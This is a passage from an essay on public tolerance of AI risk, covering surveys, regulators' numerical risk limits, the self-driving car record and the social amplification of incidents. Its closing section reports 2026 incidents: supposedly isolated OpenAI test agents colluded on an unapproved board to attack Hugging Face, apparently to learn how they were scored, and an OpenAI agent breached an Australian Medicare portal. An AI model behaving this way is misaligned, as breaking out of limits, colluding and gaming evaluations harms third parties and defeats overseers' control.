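People can dislike a use of AI without wanting to ban it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems into classes by risk. It bans some, such as software that police use to predict from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime. It puts strict requirements on others, such as software that grades exams, and leaves the rest mostly to voluntary standards. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) described 48 systems to about 1,400 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States without telling them each system's class. Ten systems were banned under the Act, 26 were strictly regulated and 12 were in the lowest class. Each participant saw four, rated the risk that each posed to 13 rights and values such as health, privacy and democracy, and chose whether it should be banned, regulated in some way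 or left alone.

The participants found nearly everything moderately risky. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings ranged from 2.57 for environmental risk to 3.76 for risk to personal data, and ratings for the law's banned class and its lowest class always differed by less than a point. Large majorities wanted regulation for systems in every class. Support for a ban reached about one in four participants for some of the systems the law bans, and people who saw more risk in a system were only slightly more likely to want it banned.

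This seems to conflict with the Swiss and German results, in which people distinguished sharply between uses, but the questions differed. Lima and colleagues asked about harm to legal rights, using one-line descriptions that left room to imagine a careful version or a reckless one, and compared averages for classes that lawyers had drawn up. People may distinguish between uses of AI in ways that don't match the legal classes. The answers on regulation also need caution, because "regulated in some way" is a comfortable middle option that could mean anything from a label to a licence nobody can obtain. The study left out the general-purpose models that the Act covers separately. It also didn't measure how much people dreaded each system, so it can't show that they would refuse to ban something they dreaded.

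Expecting benefits from AI doesn't seem to remove the wish for rules. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), based on a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults, found that people who expected benefits were more favorable to using AI, but that this expectation did not drive their views on governing it.

### Extinction and everyday harms

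Some critics worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with three online experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

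Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to press for strong rules on AI, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they conclude that campaigners should not lead with extinction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

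Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test doesn't measure any of this. People may simply think extinction unlikely, as Brauner's German participants did. Each message is also scored only relative to the others, so some theme has to come last, and the scores can't show whether an extinction message moves people more than no message at all. Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that it does at least raise fear. Participants also only reported which messages they found compelling, so the test doesn't show whether they would act on them, for example by writing to a politician.

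Trippenbach and colleagues address the most obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war. They agree that it moved the public, but note that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities. If that is right, fear of an AI catastrophe is weak partly because nobody has seen one, and a single vivid event could change that quickly.

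Other surveys also find that people worry most about harms with a human culprit. In a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025, described in *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation and deepfakes came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. The suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin. People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Much of the worry that surveys record about particular harms is therefore general unease about AI.

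Experts' concern is spread across many risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists chose the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralization of power (23.5%). Random picks would have given each area 12.5%, so even the top worry was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

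### Seven harms compared

The next table compares seven harms on the four qualities that define dread risk. The marks are judgments based on the definition, not survey ratings.

| Harm | Uncontrollable for the people affected | Involuntary | Fatal | Many deaths at once | What people have demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | A pause, mainly from campaigners and researchers |
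| AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Weapons yes, cyberattacks seldom | Weapons yes | A ban on autonomous weapons, mainly from researchers |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | No | Rules, and lawsuits against companies |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Bans, in some countries on a whole platform |
| Surveillance | Yes | Yes | Seldom | No | Rules from most people, bans from a minority |
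| Job loss | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No agreed demand, despite strong concern |
| Higher electricity bills | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Refusal of nearby data centers |

Different groups make different demands. The best-known call for a halt to training was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for an international ban on autonomous weapons. Pressure over chatbots comes from families. American searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero even after the best-known warnings of extinction, but they began to rise after news reports in August 2025 of a teenager's suicide and the lawsuit that followed it. In the survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, which covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 69% of parents were worried that their children might form a romantic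 relationship with an AI.

Sexual deepfakes led to the harshest official response. Travis M. reports that after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people, several countries investigated and some banned X. By contrast, although messages about jobs were the most compelling in the American test, participants in the accompanying focus groups rarely connected their own jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

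### What dread explains

Dread does explain some of this. Respondents in Brauner's survey rated AI in warfare and AI in the hands of criminals among the three riskiest predictions. Loss of control and autonomous weapons are also the harms for which people have demanded a halt or a ban before any disaster, whereas the response to deepfakes came only after there were victims. A defender of the dread explanation can add that surveys capture everyday worry, while dread matters most in how people interpret an accident, and AI has not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

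The risk of death does not explain well which uses of AI people refuse. People in every country that Dong and colleagues studied fear AI judges, which kill nobody. Deepfakes led to outright bans without causing deaths, while three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement by late 2025, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out. The difference may be that the public loses nothing when sexual deepfakes of people who never consented are banned, since almost nobody defends such images. The public's judgment of AI depended more on benefit than on risk, and the benefit here would be close to zero.

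Benefit also explains why the public and experts disagree about jobs. In Brauner's study, the two groups put the risk of AI destroying many jobs at almost the same level, 49 and 46. But the experts saw some benefit in it (13 on the same scale) and gave an overall verdict of 3, while the public saw a loss (−14) and gave a verdict of −34. People whose work is at stake may reasonably assume that the gains will go to somebody else. The same reasoning fits electricity bills. A higher bill is familiar, well understood and not dreaded in Slovic's sense, but the household is paying for a data center that someone else profits from. Neither Brauner's 71 predictions nor the 16 concerns in Travis M.'s survey included bills, so the role of unfairness here is inferred, not measured.

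Distrust is harder to separate from unfairness, because people tend to distrust whoever they think is taking advantage of them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as one part of a system that already works against them. In their five-country data, 42% believed AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do, and people on lower incomes worried more. Travis M. found no link between income or social class and concern about AI, but the five-country sample is about 25 times larger and matched to national populations, so it deserves more weight. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people's feelings about equality, individual responsibility, and risk and new technology in general shaped their attitudes to AI, so people would disagree about the same machine even if they agreed on how dangerous it was.

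An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the harm the same and changing who gains or who is in charge. If unfairness drives the opposition, people should be more willing to accept a data center whose owner pays for the extra power, or automation whose savings are shared with the displaced workers. If dread drives it, compensation should make little difference, because sharing the profits from a weapon doesn't make it easier to control.

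The two motives also lead to different limits. Companies can settle a grievance about jobs or bills by paying, and keep their computers running. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. That could happen, because a legislature that regulates chatbots for children gains staff and powers it can use again. But giving voters the retraining money and lower bills they asked for does not restrict how a company trains its next model.

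## How much risk people say they accept, and how much they accept in practice

Retraining money and lower bills change what people get from AI, but limiting the danger itself requires some idea of how much risk is too much. Regulators in other industries have put numbers on this, and those numbers let us compare what people say about AI risk with the risks societies already live with.

### The numbers regulators use

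HSE sets the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of wider society, such as neighbors of a chemical works. It regards a yearly risk of 1 in a million or less as broadly acceptable and usually asks for nothing more. For comparison, a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, uses a framework based on the same idea of tolerability. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Starr also proposed 1 in 10,000 as the upper bound for nuclear power, because ordinary life already carries about that much risk.

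HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several large installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political decision about one place. Like Starr, HSE inferred acceptance from what a society lives with, but in this case ministers had accepted the risk.

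HSE applies a stricter standard to proposed developments. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It does so because refusing new housing costs little compared with making existing housing safer. The same reasoning would favor strict limits on a technology before people come to depend on it.

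In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans' chance of accidental death was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. These goals guide the regulator, and exceeding them does not by itself shut a plant down.

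Aviation regulators worked backward from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, and assumed that about 100 different failures could each bring an aircraft down. Each failure then gets an equal share of the allowance:

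$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

That is one catastrophic failure of each kind in a billion hours of flight.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern tends to force action long before a risk gets that high. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historical death rate from such activities was low, but the government introduced a licensing system for adventure centers, a form of control it normally reserved for places like explosives factories and nuclear plants. Gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action, because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks. In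 these cases the public did not tolerate risks far below the official limit, and its tolerance depended on who the victims were and who was to blame.

### What AI companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The European Union and 27 countries announced they would define such thresholds too.

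*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the frameworks of 12 companies, and none gives a number comparable to HSE's. A tolerance in the engineering sense specifies a size of harm and a probability. HSE gives both, 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year, while the companies give at most the size. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and has no threshold for loss of control. Neither company states what probability of such an event would make it stop.

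Raman and colleagues note that for rare and novel disasters, estimates of risk may produce only a very broad range. Developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, as a stand-in for risk. But a capability threshold doesn't measure how much danger remains once safeguards are in place, which is what an airline passenger or a reactor's neighbor cares about. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so their standards can loosen as the industry's do, unlike a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

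### What Australians say they would accept

The 2025 edition of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) surveyed 933 Australians. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, presented results from it in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). He was arguing against the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that wanted AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, so he chose the results that bear on that dispute.

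Demand for safety was nearly unanimous, with 94% expecting AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, and 72% wanted it to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. About nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust.

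Other questions were about trade-offs between safety and the benefits of AI. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

That last refusal is hard to explain by self-interest. For someone with 40 years left to live who would certainly die in the catastrophe, the gamble offers a 99% chance of 60 years, or 59.4 years on average. They would gain on average even if the risk were 30%, since 70% of 60 is 42. People who turn it down may care about everyone else and about future generations, doubt that the benefits would arrive, or think that nobody has the right to take such a gamble for them. These are all reasonable, and the answers don't show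 which one matters.

The results are also in tension with each other. If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk of it comes to 8 million expected deaths, about as many as commercial flying would cause in 53,000 years at its present rate. Half of the sample refused that risk, so up to half may have accepted it. Almost everybody had asked for aviation-level safety, so unless many were undecided, around four in ten must have both asked for that safety and accepted the 1% risk. They may have thought the aviation question was about ordinary AI products and the other was a choice about the future of civilization. Or they may have just agreed that safety is good, since the aviation question did not ask them to give anything up for it.

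### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel's headline compares the aviation standard with expert forecasts. He puts the risk of flying at 1 death in 30 million flights, or about 150 deaths a year, and says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher. He doesn't show the calculation, but forecasts from a 2022 tournament give nearly the same ratio.

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter questions, and 89 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The organizers counted the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive and 75 years to go, the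 expected number of deaths per year is

$$\frac{0.0038 \times 8\text{ billion} + (0.0213 - 0.0038) \times 0.8\text{ billion}}{75} \approx 590{,}000,$$

where the first term covers extinction and the second covers catastrophes that stop short of it. Dividing by 150 gives about 3,900. Noetel also writes that the risk is like five Dreamliners (large Boeing airliners) crashing every day, and with 330 people on each that again comes to 600,000 deaths a year. Experts gave a 3% chance of extinction, and Noetel's upper figure for a catastrophe is 12%. Those two numbers produce 4.2 million deaths a year, or 28,000 times the toll from flying, close to the 30,000 he reports for AI experts.

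This compares a forecast with a measurement. Airlines carry billions of passengers a year, so their death rate is well known, while the whole AI figure comes from an event that has never happened. That alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, because engineers also calculate the risk of a reactor accident without waiting thousands of years to observe one, and HSE's limits apply to such calculations. But the inputs to the AI figure are harder to check. A reactor model uses the tested failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the AI figure rests on judgment, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself cautions that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over such a long period. About two thirds of the total also comes from the extinction term, on which superforecasters and experts disagreed by a factor of eight.

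The multiple of 4,000 is uncertain, but it is much more certain that AI is riskier than flying. At the present rate, flying would kill about 11,000 people in 75 years. For AI to have the same expected death toll, the chance of a catastrophe killing 800 million people would have to be about 1 in 70,000. For anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe this century is more likely than that, AI fails the aviation test.

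The same superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, or about 70 times the toll from flying. They thought most of the danger was decades away. Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Counting only the minimum death toll, these forecasts imply about 1,400 and 7,200 times the deaths from flying.

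Flying is also an unusually safe activity to compare AI with. Road traffic kills about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization, so Noetel could have written that AI is half as dangerous as roads. The next table gives several risks as a person's chance of dying in a year. The AI rows spread the tournament's forecasts evenly over the years to 2100 and over everyone alive. The smoking figure comes from an Open University teaching example, which applies smokers' death rate to Britain's rail season-ticket holders and gets more than 24,000 deaths a year, too many for any railway to stay in operation.

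| Risk or limit | Chance of death in a year |
|---|---|
| Smoking, for British smokers | 1 in 120 |
| AI, experts' forecast | 1 in 1,900 |
| Road traffic in the United States | about 1 in 8,500 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI, superforecasters' forecast | 1 in 13,500 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear goal for accidents | 1 in 2 million |
| Flying, at four flights a year | 1 in 7.5 million |

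The superforecasters' risk from AI is barely tolerable under HSE's limit for individuals, and similar to the risk Americans run on their roads. The experts' risk is about five times the limit. HSE has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people. A 2.13% chance over 75 years is about 1 in 3,500 a year, which exceeds that limit even before accounting for a death toll of 800 million. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the death toll, it would be about 1 in 80 billion a year. HSE cautions that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, so this extrapolation goes far beyond its intended use. Still, it suggests that "4,000 times riskier than flying" makes the wrong comparison. The main reason not to accept the forecast risk is that a single event could kill most people, and nobody could recover from it.

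The multiple also leaves out benefits. HSE points out that electricity kills a number of people every year and saves many more, by powering life-support machines and heating homes. AI that speeds up medical research could likewise prevent deaths, and a full comparison would subtract them. SARA's question about longer lives did include benefits, and half of the respondents still refused.

### Can people answer questions about tiny probabilities?

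SARA asked people to choose between risks of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. Economists have long tested whether people can handle questions like these by asking how much they would pay to reduce a small risk. Someone who understands the numbers should pay about twice as much for a reduction twice as large. In a 1999 review, James Hammitt and John Graham found that people's answers usually changed far less than that, if at all. In later work by Hammitt and Graham, people who saw the risk as colored dots on a page full of dots gave answers much closer to proportional.

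The format of a question can affect people's answers more than their beliefs do. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, and his colleagues asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. People who could write any percentage gave a median answer of about 5%. Others first saw examples of very rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and their median answer was far below one in a million. The two groups probably had similar opinions about AI. A percentage box makes 1% look like the smallest serious answer, although a 1% chance of extinction is enormous.

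This is a reason to be cautious about treating SARA's 1% as a threshold. People who refuse a 1% risk might well refuse 0.1% and 0.01% too, because they object to any chance of catastrophe, whatever its size. If so, the finding that half of the public refuses 1% is weak evidence of how many would accept 0.01%, which is the kind of figure a regulator would have to work with. Some of SARA's answers did vary with the quantity, since fewer people supported a 50-year delay than a ten-year one, but people understand ten years much better than a 0.5% chance.

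Even people who study AI for a living give conflicting estimates of its risks. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 specialists who had picked the AI risks that worried them most gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk a chance above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030, on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If 18 such risks were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be over 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a much lower threshold, an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happened. Together, these answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031. The MIT figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other survey's are medians, and the risks overlap. These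 differences may explain some of the gap, but the two groups still can't both be close to right.

The public sometimes sees less danger than experts do. Members of the public in the 2026 survey gave an event of that size a 35% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for the median superforecaster. So the high safety demands in SARA don't have to come from exaggerated fear, because people may consider AI less dangerous than experts do and still think the danger is too high.

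The aviation question uses a familiar comparison instead of probabilities, which makes it easier to answer but harder to interpret. It is most useful for measuring how much safety people think they are owed. To see how much risk they accept in practice, researchers need to look at a use of AI that has already caused deaths and compare its record with that of humans doing the same task.

### How much safer than a human driver

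Self-driving cars are the best available test of how much risk people will accept from AI. US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so we can ask how much lower that rate must be before people will allow self-driving cars.

Peng Liu and two colleagues surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Different participants saw different frequencies of traffic accidents, attributed either to human drivers or to self-driving cars, and said whether they found the risk acceptable. Acceptance fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency, so the researchers fitted one curve for human drivers and another for self-driving cars, then compared the frequencies at which equal shares of participants accepted each. For people to tolerate the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The risk that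 half of the participants would broadly accept was about 100 times lower than the present risk from traffic. The highest risk HSE will tolerate for the public is also 100 times the level it considers broadly acceptable.

*How safe is safe enough?* (2021), by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, reports three studies with 4,566 people. It also found that consumers wanted self-driving cars to be extremely safe, perhaps safer than the cars could be, and traced this to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average. A driver who thinks she is twice as safe as average sees no gain in a car that is only 50% safer than average. The researchers tried to weaken these biases and largely failed. They concluded that advocates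 of the technology might be wrong to emphasize safety so heavily, and might do better to promote the cars on other grounds.

The belief that one drives better than average is partly accurate, because a minority of bad drivers raises the average death rate and most drivers are safer than that average. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American traffic deaths, and speeding and exhausted drivers account for many of the others. A sober, careful driver should therefore want a self-driving car that is safer than careful drivers. If that driver's risk is half the average, the car should be at least twice as safe as the average driver. That explains some of Liu's factor of four to five but very little of the factor of 100.

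Khlaaf and Myers West have a different objection to using average human performance as the safety standard. They argue that a safety-critical system should avoid causing harm, and that machines fail in ways people don't, so matching human performance on a task overall doesn't make a system safe. An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A car that halved passenger deaths but hit more pedestrians could have a better overall record than human drivers, but pedestrians would have good reason to reject it.

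Expectations about money and work also affect acceptance. Park, Kim and Moon surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in July 2019 for *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (2025). Acceptance of the cars depended on perceived risk, how much people knew about the technology, the image they had of it, and how they felt about it when they imagined being taxi drivers. In their review of earlier research, the researchers report that public fear rose and fell with the number of reported accidents.

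### What happened on the roads

Nobody could have shown that the early cars met any of these standards. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the reason for the research organization RAND in 2016. If human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that is exactly as safe has a chance of $e^{-rm}$ of driving $m$ miles without killing anyone, where $r$ is that death rate. To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as people, that chance has to fall to 5%:

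$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles without a single death.}$$

American states let companies test and then sell rides long before any fleet had come close to that distance.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The backup driver was looking at a phone. Uber's cars had driven about 3 million miles by then, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had less than a 4% chance of killing someone over that distance. The crash was therefore evidence against Uber's system, although one death is too few to establish a rate. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state a week later. The company stopped testing everywhere for about nine months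 and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

In surveys by AAA, the American motoring organization, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% about a month after the crash. But stated fear did not determine what Arizona allowed, and the state let other companies continue. In December 2018 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a commercial taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, a few miles from where Herzberg had died. Its cars had backup drivers at first, and in 2020 Waymo began offering the public rides without them.

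The next serious test came in San Francisco. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides at any hour, over the objections of city officials. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

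Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise admitted sending federal investigators a false report. That December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the cost and the competition.

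A month before the crash, Cruise had reported about three quarters fewer collisions with a risk of meaningful injury than human ride-hailing drivers had. That would make its cars roughly four times as safe, which is close to Liu's tolerable level. But the low average did not help when one of its cars did something that almost no human driver would do, and regulators thought the company had hidden it. This is the sort of machine-specific failure that Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind, made worse by distrust of the company. A human driver had hit the woman first and fled, but that did not lead to a suspension of other human drivers.

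Waymo kept its permit and grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to more than 250,000 by April 2025 and around 400,000 by February 2026. Its own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes were rare, so the 85% figure is uncertain, and the distance was far too short to draw firm conclusions about deaths. If that reduction holds, the cars are between six and seven times as safe as human drivers on serious injuries, which is above Liu's lower standard but far below the higher one.

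Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal agencies investigated, and Waymo kept its permits.

Support for driverless taxis rose in San Francisco, where people saw the cars every day, from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group. Nationally, AAA still found in early 2025 that 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and only 13% would trust one. These results don't conflict, because most Americans had never been near a self-driving car. But they don't show that familiarity caused the increase in San Francisco, because people there had also seen Waymo's safety record, and the company with the worst accident had left the city.

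### How well stated demands predicted permission

The safety demands were poor predictors of what officials would allow. Arizona and California opened their roads to self-driving cars before anyone could know whether the cars were as safe as human drivers, let alone 100 times safer. The fear AAA recorded did not stop them. People who would never get into a robotaxi don't have to, and they have little reason to lobby against one, so most people who give strict answers to surveys never act on them. Officials also had their own reasons to allow the cars, such as investment and the hope of fewer deaths.

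The surveys were a better guide to which mistakes would damage companies. Liu's participants and the regulators both held machines to a stricter standard than they held people. One death led Uber to stop all its tests for months, in a year when more than 36,000 people died in American traffic. The reaction to Cruise fits the algorithm aversion that Shariff and colleagues describe, in which a machine's error damages confidence more than a person's. However, the penalties fell on particular companies and not on the technology, and a record of fewer crashes did not protect a company that had lost the regulators' trust.

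Where opposition did keep self-driving cars out, safety was often not the main issue. In February 2026 New York's governor dropped a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because the legislature did not support it. Taxi drivers and transport unions had fought the plan over jobs, and making the cars safer would not have removed that objection.

Two features of self-driving cars limit what we can infer from them about other AI. Injuries are visible, and a state agency that learns of an injured pedestrian can withdraw a company's permit the same month. Every mile also adds evidence, so over the years a company can show that its cars are safer than human drivers, and doubters can change their minds. Neither is true of the catastrophic risks in the SARA survey. A developer can't show that it will keep control of a powerful model the way a car company can drive 275 million miles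 and learn from the few failures along the way, because the first failure might be catastrophic. Yet SARA's respondents wanted the standard met in advance, whereas self-driving car companies got permission to use the roads before they had the evidence.

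## How incidents change public tolerance

Uber stopped its tests for months after one crash, and Cruise lost its driverless permit after another. In both cases the consequences went well beyond the injuries. Slovic's idea of signal value explains part of this, since people treat an accident with a new technology as a warning. Nearly everyone hears about the accident from reporters, officials, campaigners or friends, who can make it sound worse or milder than it was. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) tries to describe this whole process. It uses "social amplification" to mean the way media, institutions and groups make a hazard's effects larger or smaller than its direct harm.

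### From an event to its consequences

In their account people first pass on information about an event and then respond to it. In more detail, with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as the main example, it goes like this:

1. Something happens that people can read as a sign of danger. It may be an accident, a leak, or only a report that someone was exposed. At Three Mile Island the reactor released some radioactivity, though probably not enough to kill anybody.
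2. "Amplification stations" relay the news. These include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the media, activist groups and people's own friends. Each passes on some of what it received, drops the rest and adds something.
3. The information frightens people more if there is a lot of it, if experts dispute it, if it is dramatic, or if it calls up a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud. During the accident, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days.
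4. People interpret what they have heard, using mental shortcuts and the opinions of their own group. They ask what the event says about the future and may come to shun a place or company linked to it. If political parties take up the issue, opinions harden and new information changes few minds.
5. The reaction has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lower property prices, protests and stricter rules. People then react to these in turn, so the effects can spread from one company to its industry and on to other technologies.

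Experts can start the distortion. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide while the public was worried about food and groundwater. The agency focused on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded gasoline also exposed many people to the chemical. As a result, reporters and politicians heard from the start about contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

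Kasperson and colleagues also describe how the reaction to an incident can hurt companies that had no part in it. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%. Waymo avoided a similar loss when Cruise failed, but other AI companies can't count on the public to distinguish them from a competitor that has an incident.

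The same process can reduce concern about a risk. In the 1980s Americans worried little about radon gas in their homes, driving without seat belts, or aflatoxins, potent carcinogens found in peanut butter. People had lived with these hazards for years without noticing any harm, and no dramatic event had drawn attention to them. So an incident should fade from attention if it happens in a familiar system, gets little coverage, causes no disagreement among experts and doesn't worry the neighbors. Personal experience can raise or lower concern. Living through a tornado alarms people, while thousands of uneventful car journeys reassure drivers.

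Kasperson and colleagues gave no thresholds in their social amplification of risk framework, which they called "fledgling", and left open whether it could ever predict particular reactions. That is a serious weakness, because a large reaction counts as amplification and a small one as attenuation, so no outcome can refute the theory. A researcher at the James Hutton Institute in Scotland also questioned the metaphor, asking whether an amplified risk is "louder or riskier", that is, whether people hear more about the danger or the danger itself grows. Both can happen. After Three Mile Island, safety checks led operators around the world to carry out more reactor shutdowns and restarts, which are the riskiest phases of operation. A fair test of the framework has to judge the conditions of an event before looking at the public's reaction.

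### What happened in 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

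A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".
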